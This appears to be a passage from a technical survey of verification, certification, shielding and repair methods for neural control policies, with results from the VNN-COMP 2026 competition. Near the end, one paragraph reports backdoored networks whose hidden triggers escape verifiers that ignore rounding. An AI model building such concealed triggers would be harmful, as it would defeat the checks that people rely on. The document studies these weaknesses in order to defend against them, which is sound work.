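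CountingProVe, an approximate method from the violation-rate paper, combines sampling with exact counting. It repeatedly cuts the box so that about half of the sampled violations fall on each side, and keeps one side at random, until an exact count is feasible. After s cuts, multiplying that count by 2ˢ gives an estimate that is correct on average. By Markov's inequality, the estimate is at least 2^β times the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^β and takes the lowest of t results, so its lower bound on the violation rate is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt), or about one in a thousand for β = 1 and t = 10. This bound can justify rejecting a policy but not approving one, because the true rate may be higher.

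### Mapping the region

Retraining a policy or blocking its bad actions requires knowing which inputs cause them. The set of all inputs that lead to a given output is called a preimage. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes inner and outer approximations of this set using the linear bounds described earlier. A verifier uses only the minimum of such a bound, but PREMAP keeps all the inputs for which the bound is conclusive.

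For the two-neuron policy with ε at 0.8, linear relaxation with α = 1 gives

m ≥ 0.19x₁ + 1.81x₂ + 1.01

The robot certainly turns wherever the right-hand side is positive, so all the bad observations lie in the remaining 8.6% of the square. This over-approximation is about four times the size of the real strip. PREMAP needs an upper bound on m to find observations that are certainly bad. The first such bound is too loose to identify any, but after a split at the first ReLU, m is at most 2x₂ + 1.5 wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. Every observation there with x₂ below −0.75 is bad, and these make up 95% of the strip. PREMAP chooses its slopes and splits to bring the two approximations closer in volume, and it describes each as a set of non-overlapping, flat-sided shapes.

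ε-ProVe, the method in the paper on enumerating safe regions, replaces the bounds with samples. It draws n random inputs from a box and accepts the box if all of them fall on the same side of the requirement. Otherwise it halves the box. The samples may miss a small pocket of exceptions, but if exceptions filled more than a share 1 − R of the box, all n samples would miss them with probability below Rⁿ.

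*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which is designed to produce maps with fewer pieces. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs with the network's choices and trains many small decision trees to predict the labels. Each tree cuts X into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every sample has the wanted label. It then draws new samples from each box and discards the box if any of them lacks that label. To limit such exceptions to 0.5% of a box with 99.9% confidence, it needs ln 0.001 / ln 0.995, or 1,379 samples. Leaving out this step raised the error on two of the tasks below from 0.3% to about 3.5%.

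The 99.9% applies to each box separately. If 1,000 candidate boxes were all slightly over the limit, about one would pass. RF-ProVe also draws no new samples when a box already contains enough of the original ones, even though it selected that box because those samples agreed.

Coverage is the share of the true region that a map includes, and error is the share of the map that lies outside the region. In the two-neuron example, a single box from 0.75 to 1.8 in x₁ and from −0.8 to −0.75 in x₂ has 97.7% coverage and no error. Starting the box at x₁ = 0.70 instead raises the coverage to 100% and the error to 2.3%.

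The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reprints the results of the RF-ProVe experiments. Each cell gives coverage, error and time:

| Task | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (advice to climb or descend) | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| Cart-Pole | – | 75.5%, 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
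| Lunar lander | – | 75.1%, 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Aircraft rejoin | – | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

The target was 75% coverage for Cart-Pole and the lunar lander and 90% for the other two tasks. The exact method could not handle the larger networks. On the VCAS task, accepting 90.8% coverage made PREMAP about 500 times faster than the exact method without adding error. ε-ProVe was the fastest on two tasks, but on the aircraft rejoin task it produced 4,929 boxes and had memory problems. RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target on that task, and it needed 136 boxes.

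The experiments mapped the inputs on which the policy picks one particular action over the others, although the survey calls these regions unsafe. In Cart-Pole, they are the inputs on which the policy pushes the cart in one direction. The table therefore shows how fast each method can map a common decision, and rare mistakes may be much harder to map. If a mistake occupied 0.005% of X, RF-ProVe's 20,000 random inputs would contain about one example of it, too few to learn a box from. A map with 90% coverage leaves out a tenth of the region, so a shield that treated every input outside the map as safe would not block the mistakes in that tenth.

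### Vulnerable inputs during training

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the adversarial rate of thousands of policies. This rate is the percentage of the input domain on which a policy breaks a safety requirement. Their tool, ProVe, computes it by splitting the domain into smaller and smaller boxes.

Their main test, Jumping World, is a grid on which an agent jumps from cell to cell towards a target and must not jump onto an obstacle that its sensors detect. The agent's reading of its own position is off by up to half a cell, which should not matter for this rule. The 25 agents tested, five from each of five training runs, each took about 120,000 actions without a collision. Yet the adversarial rates for the five training runs were between 0.05% and 0.09%, and agents that started near vulnerable inputs collided about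 1% to 2% of the time.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification finds flaws that random sampling misses. Much of the difference comes from how the inputs were chosen. Drawing inputs evenly from the domain would find a violation about once in every 1,100 to 2,000 draws, without any verifier. If ordinary play had covered the domain that evenly, its 120,000 actions would have hit vulnerable inputs 60 to 108 times, so the agents must rarely have gone near them.

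They repeated the test with a simulated Turtlebot 4 that had 15 lidar readings. Five policies collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and had adversarial rates of 0.8% to 2.8%. When the robot started near a policy's own vulnerable inputs, it collided in 17% to 23% of runs. When four of the policies started near the fifth policy's vulnerable inputs, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs. Vulnerable inputs are therefore specific to each network, and mapping them for one policy does little to locate them for another trained in the same way.

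The weak spots also move during training. For one Jumping World agent, the most vulnerable area was in the lower left of the grid after 440 training updates and near the upper right after 500, although the agent performed about equally well throughout. Retraining on known violations may therefore just create new ones elsewhere. A map is also valid only for the exact weights it was computed from.

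Larger networks had higher failure rates. Between networks with two layers of 32 neurons and those with six layers of 256, the average rose from 0.09% to 0.20% in Jumping World and from 1.7% to 4.6% in robot navigation. Each average covers only four policies, and in navigation the results for the three smaller sizes overlap heavily, so only the largest stands out. The activation function made no consistent difference.

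### Why a small region can matter

The share of the input space where a policy fails equals its probability of failure only if inputs are drawn uniformly at random, which is not how a robot encounters them on a journey or how an attacker chooses them. In a doorway, for example, each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs might stay within a tenth of its range. These observations fill a billionth of the input space, so a policy that fails only on these observations would have a violation rate of at most 0.0000001%, but the robot could still collide every time it goes through the door.

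In the two-neuron example, evenly distributed sensor noise makes the robot drive forward 2.1% of the time. If it faces the same decision 100 times with new noise each time, it has an 88% chance of driving forward at least once. An attacker limited to the same noise range can pick a point in the strip every time, so the robot fails at the first decision.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues mentions measuring an unsafe region by its probability instead of its size. This weights the doorway by how often the policy encounters it, but it requires knowing how often each input occurs, which depends on both the environment and the policy.

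### Failure rates from sampled runs

The simplest way to give each situation its proper weight is to run the policy and count failures. If a run fails with probability ε or more, n independent runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting a limit δ on that probability gives the number of runs needed:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, a test of this length would reveal a failure at least 95% of the time.

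Nobody has to write down equations of motion, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network. That number does grow as failures become rarer. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. In the simulations of the ACAS Xu networks with a closing vertical gap, about one encounter in 21 million led to a near collision. Showing that a system does better would take 63 million encounters without one.

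The calculation changes when engineers use the same runs to fit something, because the runs are then no longer an independent test of it. Scenario optimisation corrects for this. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use it to fit a boundary around the states from which a policy behaves safely. If they fit d parameters to N runs and k of the runs break the safety rule, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ when

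C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

Here i ranges from 0 to k + d − 1, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from N. With one parameter and no failures, this reduces to the rule above. With ten parameters and no failures, the number of runs needed rises from 2,995 to about 15,700.

Prashant and Easwaran trained policies further on states where safety was in doubt, then estimated how often the policies violated safety. With 1,000 runs and δ at 0.001, they put the rate between 9% and 18% for the four-legged robot Ant and between 10% and 15% for Cart-Pole. The same amount of ordinary training gave upper limits of 45% and 43%. They calculated these figures with a shortened formula that does not follow from the full one. For one parameter and no failures, the shortened formula gives a failure rate of zero even after a single run, so the true limits are probably higher.

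All these guarantees assume that the policy will face the same mix of situations in use as in the test, as Prashant and Easwaran state explicitly. So 3,000 successful runs among wooden boxes do not give an upper bound on how often a Turtlebot will hit a glass door, and no number of runs with random sensor noise gives an upper bound on the harm an attacker can do by choosing the noise.

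## Safety certificates, simpler policies and shields

Reachability analysis follows a network step by step, and both the computation it needs and its error usually grow with each step. It is often easier to obtain a proof for unlimited time by working with a function of the state that never rises, a simpler copy of the policy, or a component that can overrule the network.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

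A barrier function E assigns a number to every state. Landers and Doryab give three conditions for it:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the policy takes the system from s to s′

Every run starts at or below zero and E never rises, so no run can reach an unsafe state, however long it lasts.

The cart whose policy halves its distance from zero at every step starts between −1 and 1. If there are walls at −2 and 2, the function E(x) = x² − 1 meets all the conditions. It equals 3 at the walls and is at most 0 at the starting positions, and one step changes it from x² − 1 to 0.25x² − 1, which is never higher. This single calculation replaces computing the whole series of reachable sets.

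A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a goal state. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and every step must shrink it by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(s)

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the system approaches the goal. For the cart, V(x) = x² works because each step divides it by four.

Many systems settle only from some starting states, which make up the region of attraction. Suppose the cart's track slopes down on both sides, so that its next position is 0.5x + x³. A cart at 0.8 rolls to 0.912, farther from zero. With κ = 0.1, V shrinks fast enough only for positions within 0.67 of zero. A cart that starts in this range stays there, because V only falls, and ends up at zero. The true region of attraction extends to 0.707, so this proof covers about 95% of it.

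### Training a policy together with its certificate

Nobody knows a suitable V for a neural policy in advance, so researchers train one, often as a second network. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states. Violations can remain between the samples, and Manganaris and colleagues add that the chosen kind of network may be unable to represent any valid certificate. The usual remedy is to search for a state that violates the conditions after training, add it to the training data, train again and repeat.

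Suppose the policy's action on the sloping track is −kx, with k = 0.5 at first. The search finds x = 0.8, where one step raises V from 0.64 to 0.83. Retraining on this counterexample might raise k to 1. The next position is then x³, so the cart moves from 0.8 to 0.51, and the proved region grows from 0.67 to 0.97. Only the policy changes in this example, but the loop normally adjusts V as well.

Earlier versions of this loop ran a slow exact solver in every round. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, searched for counterexamples with gradient attacks and used a verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. They also changed what the verifier has to prove. Within a chosen box, every state must either satisfy the Lyapunov condition and remain in the box after one step, or have a V value of at least ρ. The states in the box with V below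 ρ form the proved region, and repeated checks find the largest ρ that can be verified.

Older methods required V to fall throughout the box, even at states from which the policy could not recover. They then certified only the largest set of the form "V below a limit" that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate how much this can leave out with a policy that shrinks two coordinates by 10% per step. The policy succeeds from every point in a square box, but with V = x₁² + x₂² the older methods certify only the circle inside the square, or 79% of its area. The certified share shrinks in higher dimensions, where the corresponding ball fills 8% of a six-dimensional box and 1.6% of an eight-dimensional one.

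Their verification times were:

| System | Dimensions | Policy observes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Full state | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Full state | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Full state | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | 4 | Angle only | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 8 | Six lidar rays | 8.9 hours |

When a policy lacks the full state, another network estimates it, and the certificate must also cover the errors of that estimate, which doubles the number of dimensions. For the fully observed pendulum and the vehicle, the proved region contains every region the earlier methods proved. For the quadrotors, Yang and colleagues show the regions as two-dimensional slices. Under the older conditions, attacks always found violations in the quadrotor tasks, so there was nothing to verify.

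They also found that an earlier verifier had skipped parts of the box for a six-dimensional aircraft system. A corrected version failed to certify that system. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) addresses the same problem and uses branch and bound during training.

These guarantees hold for a policy together with its certificate, in a given model. The certificate does not have to run on the robot. The equations of motion must be exact, and only the starting state and its first estimate can be uncertain. The lidar in the quadrotor task has no noise, so the proof does not show that the policy is robust to altered observations.

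### Copying the network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the reading straight ahead below 0.4 metres?". *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, which trains such a tree to imitate a network. VIPER first runs the network, records its actions and fits a tree to them. It then runs the tree, adds the actions the network would have taken in the states the tree reached, and fits a new tree. It repeats this step for many rounds and keeps the best tree.

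The return a tree loses is the difference in value between the network's action and the tree's, summed over the states the tree visits. A mistake loses little return in open space but may lose all of it in front of a wall. VIPER therefore samples a state more often when its best and worst actions differ greatly in value. In the Atari game Pong, this weighting produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while imitation without it needed 7,967 nodes.

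Bastani and colleagues proved a decision tree correct in a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom. The box is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. They only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after every return. Because the ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear, the SMT solver Z3 could search all 40 steps for a starting state from which the paddle misses.

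The tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in its test games, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. The original network did not fail from that state, so the copying had introduced the flaw. Bastani and colleagues made two corrected versions, one with an extra question at the top of the tree and one with the paddle lengthened from 8 units to 9. Z3 then proved that neither version ever loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

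A tree's robustness is also easy to compute. Each leaf assigns one action to a box of observations. The largest safe ε at an observation is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Suppose a robot drives forward only if the reading ahead is above 0.4 metres and the reading to its left is above 0.2, and otherwise turns. If the readings are 0.30 and 0.15, both must rise, by 0.10 and 0.05, before it drives forward, so it keeps turning for any ε up to 0.10.

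For the 769-node Pong tree, this took under three seconds at each of five states, and the answers ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For a network trained on the same inputs, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds at four of the states and timed out after an hour at the fifth. The tree's inputs are numbers such as the ball's position and speed, and its certificate does not cover the software that extracts them from the screen.

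The Pong tree matched the original network's score of 21. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues did not verify that tree. Their two cart-pole proofs relied on simplified physics. One covers only the first ten steps of a linear model. The other uses a polynomial approximation and proves stability for starting states within 0.03 of upright and at rest. For that proof they had to train a new tree to imitate a conventional controller, because neither the original network nor the tree copied from it was stable.

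PIRL (programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning) instead replaces the network with a short, readable program that imitates it, for example one that controls a car's acceleration. It searches among programs similar to its current one for one that imitates the network more closely, and ordinary program verifiers can then check the result. According to Landers and Doryab, such a program can perform far worse than the network. A successor, PROPEL, alternates between improving the policy by gradient steps and converting it back into a program.

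A proof about a tree or program copied from a network applies only to the copy, so engineers who want the guarantee have to deploy the copy instead of the network.

### Overruling the network

A shield keeps the network in charge most of the time. REVEL, which Landers and Doryab describe in their survey, combines a network f with a simple fallback policy g and a set φ of states. A verifier has proved that φ contains no unsafe states and that the system never leaves it under g. In state s, REVEL computes every next state that f's action could lead to in the worst case, P(s, f(s)), and applies this rule:

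- If P(s, f(s)) lies inside φ, take the action f(s).
- Otherwise, take the action g(s).

Either way, the next state is in φ, so a system that starts in φ stays safe forever. The proof does not depend on the network's weights.

Suppose a robot drives 0.20 metres per step, or up to 0.25 if its wheels slip, and the fallback is to stop. Let φ be all positions at least 0.10 metres from a wall. At 0.40 metres from the wall, the shield lets the network drive, since the robot will still be at least 0.15 metres away after the step. At 0.30 metres, the robot could end up 0.05 metres away, so the shield stops it.

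REVEL also keeps the system safe during training. It starts with a handwritten fallback. After each round of training, it fits a new fallback to the improved policy and proves a new φ for it, so the shield becomes less restrictive as the network learns.

For a heavier vehicle, φ must account for stopping distances. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derived such a set for a car following another on a single lane. A car at speed v that brakes at rate b travels v²/(2b) before stopping. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the rear car can reliably brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the front car might brake at 9. They need 90 and 50 metres to stop, so the rear car must stay more than 40 metres behind, plus a car's length. If its controller reacts only once per second, it may keep its speed only if the gap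 is another 30 metres longer. Otherwise it must brake.

Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a controller following these rules never causes a collision, for any trip length and any values of the constants. They trained a network in a highway simulator and tested it from 1,000 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. In these tests, the front car braked hard and the rear car's brakes were at their weakest. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of the runs. It never crashed with a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking, or with a shield that chose the safe action the network ranked highest. Each method raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5.

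A second, smaller network, trained with frequent emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. A verifier still found 11,059 regions of inputs on which the network broke the rules, and simulations started from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic.

The proof applies to the written description of the car, which the simulator did not match. In the supplied settings, "brake" lowered a target speed, so a car doing 10 metres per second would accelerate when told to brake if its target dropped from 20 to 15. Prebet and colleagues had to change the settings and train their own networks. Even then, the car crashed 221 times in simulation despite braking as the proof requires. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

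### Shielding only where it is needed

Checking every action with a shield takes time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and found none that was safe on every input. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best policies had collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6%, which a shield reduced to zero. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions but made the policies 31 to 40 times slower.

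The method works out beforehand where the shield can stay off. ε-ProVe, the sampling method for mapping safe regions, divides the input space into boxes that look safe or unsafe, and the exact verifier Marabou checks the ones that look safe. The remaining boxes, about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, are merged into fewer, larger ones to make the lookup faster. The shield runs only when an observation falls into one of these merged boxes.

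| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Slowdown, shield on only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Steps with the shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

Corsi and colleagues gave their shield 1,000 formulas to check, so a simpler shield would cause smaller slowdowns. Verification took about two hours per policy in Particle World. The team skipped it for robot navigation, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. The shield also may not choose the best safe action.

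In all these methods, the guarantee applies only to the network and shield together, so if engineers remove the shield to save time, the network is as unsafe as it was before.

### Repairing a controller

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand after studying one counterexample. Repairing a larger policy is harder because the mistake may come long before the failure. For example, if a car is already going too fast to brake in time, changing its last action will not prevent a crash.

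Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automated the search for the right moment with a method called ReachECO. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Theirs consist of lookup tables instead of ordinary neurons, though gradient descent can still train them. ReachECO works as follows:

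1. Compute the reachable sets until one of them leads to an unsafe state.
2. Look for another action that keeps every possible next state safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a safe series of actions that is one step longer.
4. Choose one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, staying close to the original controller.
5. Resume the reachability analysis from the earliest step affected.

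Kresse and colleagues prove that the method always stops and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. However, it may stop without an answer.

ReachECO repaired five adaptive cruise controllers and proved all of them safe for unlimited time. It took about 19 seconds per controller when it was given only the fact that a collision is unsafe. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the cells. Retraining the same controllers on counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97%. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

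A controller for a small car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but its reachable sets included an unsafe state after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough to certify the controller. Some of these changes may have been unnecessary because the reachable sets are over-approximations.

ReachECO also certified three repaired controllers for the spacecraft docking task from the yearly competition, after changing less than 0.001% of the cells in each. The guarantee applies to the repaired controllers themselves, so they need no separate monitor. ReachECO cannot repair the competition's own controller, which is an ordinary neural network.

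### How much is left to verify

Marzari and colleagues object that certificates shift the work of verification without removing it, and the same objection applies to trees and shields. Someone still has to prove that the tree is correct or that the fallback is safe. The usual reply is that the remaining part is smaller and easier to check.

The reply is convincing for shields. In the highway study, the proofs about the safety rules took about three minutes of computing in total, while the analysis of the two networks took 3.6 and 1.9 hours. People had to write the model and guide the proofs, but the proofs stay valid if engineers replace the network. Decision trees do well on small tasks, where checks took seconds instead of minutes. Harder tasks need larger trees, and nobody knows in advance whether a good small one exists.

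Lyapunov functions support the reply least. They make it enough to check one step instead of an unlimited number, but the condition for that step involves the policy, the physics and the Lyapunov function V together. Checking it took almost nine hours for a system with eight dimensions, and Yang and colleagues name the number of dimensions as the main obstacle to extending the method.

All of these methods still need a model of the environment, except the tree's robustness calculation, which needs only the tree. Marzari and colleagues add that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small tasks with discrete states. The highway shield handles continuous motion, but only in one lane and with rules that people derived by hand.

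A shield also relies on sensors. If an attacker makes a wall at 0.20 metres look 0.35 metres away, the shield lets the robot drive, and if the wheels slip, the robot hits the wall. To cover sensor errors of up to 0.15 metres, the shield would have to stop the robot at any reading below 0.50 metres instead of 0.35. The robot would then be safe against such errors, but it could no longer reach a target close to a wall.

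## How large a network the tools can handle and whether their answers are right

Most of the proofs described so far depend on a neural network verifier, a program that can run out of time or contain bugs. The best evidence on both problems comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020.

### The 2026 competition

Each instance in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) scores 100. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and all tools ran on rented machines of equal cost.

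Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools. These are the top six, plus a deliberately simple one that came ninth:

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Proved | Refuted | Share solved | Counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
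| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 53% | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

The last column includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so it is not a count of false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool that came last, had 955 incorrect results. Its developer partly blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished within 3% of the winner.

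α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate depends on the choice of benchmarks, so its rate on new problems could differ. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and the top two tools solved all of those. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also decide how hard they are, and for several image benchmarks they removed the cases that a basic method could already prove. Other benchmarks are easy enough that SuperSimple solved nearly every instance by running a gradient attack and then computing linear bounds without branching. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

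*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the previous year's report, covers seven tools and 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It solved 2,575 instances in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but the set of problems also grew, so the increase does not measure progress. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth. On the sentence classifiers, it earned 9,630 points for correct answers and lost 12,900 for 86 incorrect ones, so it scored zero on that benchmark.

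Some of the original checks on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

A network's parameters are its weights and constants. Their number is the usual measure of a network's size, but it predicts verification difficulty poorly:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
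|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 10% |
| Neural safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% | 92% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% | 60% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
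| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 83% |

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero. The networks also have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space instead of splitting on neurons. Dividing the input space is infeasible with thousands of inputs. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 200 concern image classifiers.

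The size of the input set also affects how hard a property is to verify. The properties of VGG16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, the input set is close to a single point, and few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. The smallest network in the table has a large input set, because each of its properties must hold at every state in a ring around the goal where the Lyapunov function lies between two limits. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties. PyRAT found eight of the 12 violations but proved no properties. The benchmark models the quadrotor's motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

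Unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be positive or negative, add to the difficulty even when they leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a neuron's input x always lies between 1 and 2, so that its ReLU simply outputs x. The expression

ReLU(x − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x) + 1.5

also equals x, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A benchmark called ReluSplitter exploits this effect. It rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

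The type of network also matters. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 vision transformer instances, even though the networks have only two or three layers and each input value may change by at most 1/255. Transformers use attention and softmax, which do not split into linear pieces the way a ReLU does. The designers had already simplified the networks to make verification feasible, and the simplified networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

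How a network was trained can affect the difficulty of verifying it more than the size of the perturbation budget does. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed another benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of several image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A network trained and tested with a budget of 2/255 timed out on 6.6% of the images, while one with the same architecture, trained and tested at 8/255, timed out on only 1.3%. The second network misclassifies more images, which need no proof, and this explains part of the difference. But even among correctly classified images, it timed out on 2.3%, against 7.9% for the first network. Training for a large budget seems to produce networks that are easier to verify but less accurate, with an accuracy of 57% instead of 84%. Widening the networks doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255.

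Few of the competition's networks come from reinforcement learning. When Marzari and colleagues compared running times on a set of policies, tools based on bound propagation outpaced exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well.

### Proofs that no other tool can check

The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, and the other then loses points. If nobody finds a counterexample, every claimed proof earns full points.

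This rule can reward a tool that doesn't prove its answers. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports a proof if the extremes it finds satisfy the property. Its developer calls these answers unsound because the search can miss the true extremes. In 2026 SobolBox received credit for 204 reported proofs, 115 of them on ACAS Xu, and lost points for only two answers. The 115 ACAS Xu answers are right, because other tools proved the same properties.

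On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Marabou also reported proving every vision transformer instance in 2023, but the organisers later found those results unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's answers may all be correct, but this benchmark is poorly suited to catching errors because its designers removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so any violations that remain are hard to find.

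Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by building networks with violations that they had planted themselves:

1. Choose an input and a random point within ε of it, and assign that point a wrong label.
2. Train the network to give the point the wrong label by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks around the input. Reuse perturbations from several recent rounds, because training only on new ones tends to undo the resistance to old ones.
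4. Discard the case if a stronger attack finds a violation or if the planted point does not get the wrong label.

Zhou and colleagues planted 206 such counterexamples in 26 networks, and any tool that claims to have proved the property in one of these cases has a bug. They also included cases with nothing planted, so that developers could not assume every property was false. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. A tool that passes may still be unsound, because other networks may trigger other bugs.

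The 2026 competition included a smaller benchmark of this kind, with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of them and proved 14, with one incorrect result. Vibecheck found valid counterexamples for 39 and proved 14, with no incorrect results, while NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results. The best tools can now find most of the planted violations, so this version is less useful for catching their false proofs.

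A more general remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Checking a counterexample only requires running the network once, but a proof that none exists can be very long, because the verifier may have had to split the problem into many cases. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for Marabou. Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and used rounded numbers, so it could make rounding errors too. A later one computes exactly but runs more slowly. It uses Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove that the checker is correct. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though the organisers named this as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

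### Exact numbers and rounded ones

A property proved for a network that computes with exact numbers can fail when the numbers are rounded. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Jia and Rinard developed an algorithm that searches for inputs on which the rounded network violates a property proved for the exact one. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors, hidden triggers that change the output, and a verifier that ignores rounding cannot detect them.

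In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves the number unchanged. So 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order of its additions. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not specify that order. Parallel hardware can change it from run to run, and some software switches between ways of computing the same layer.

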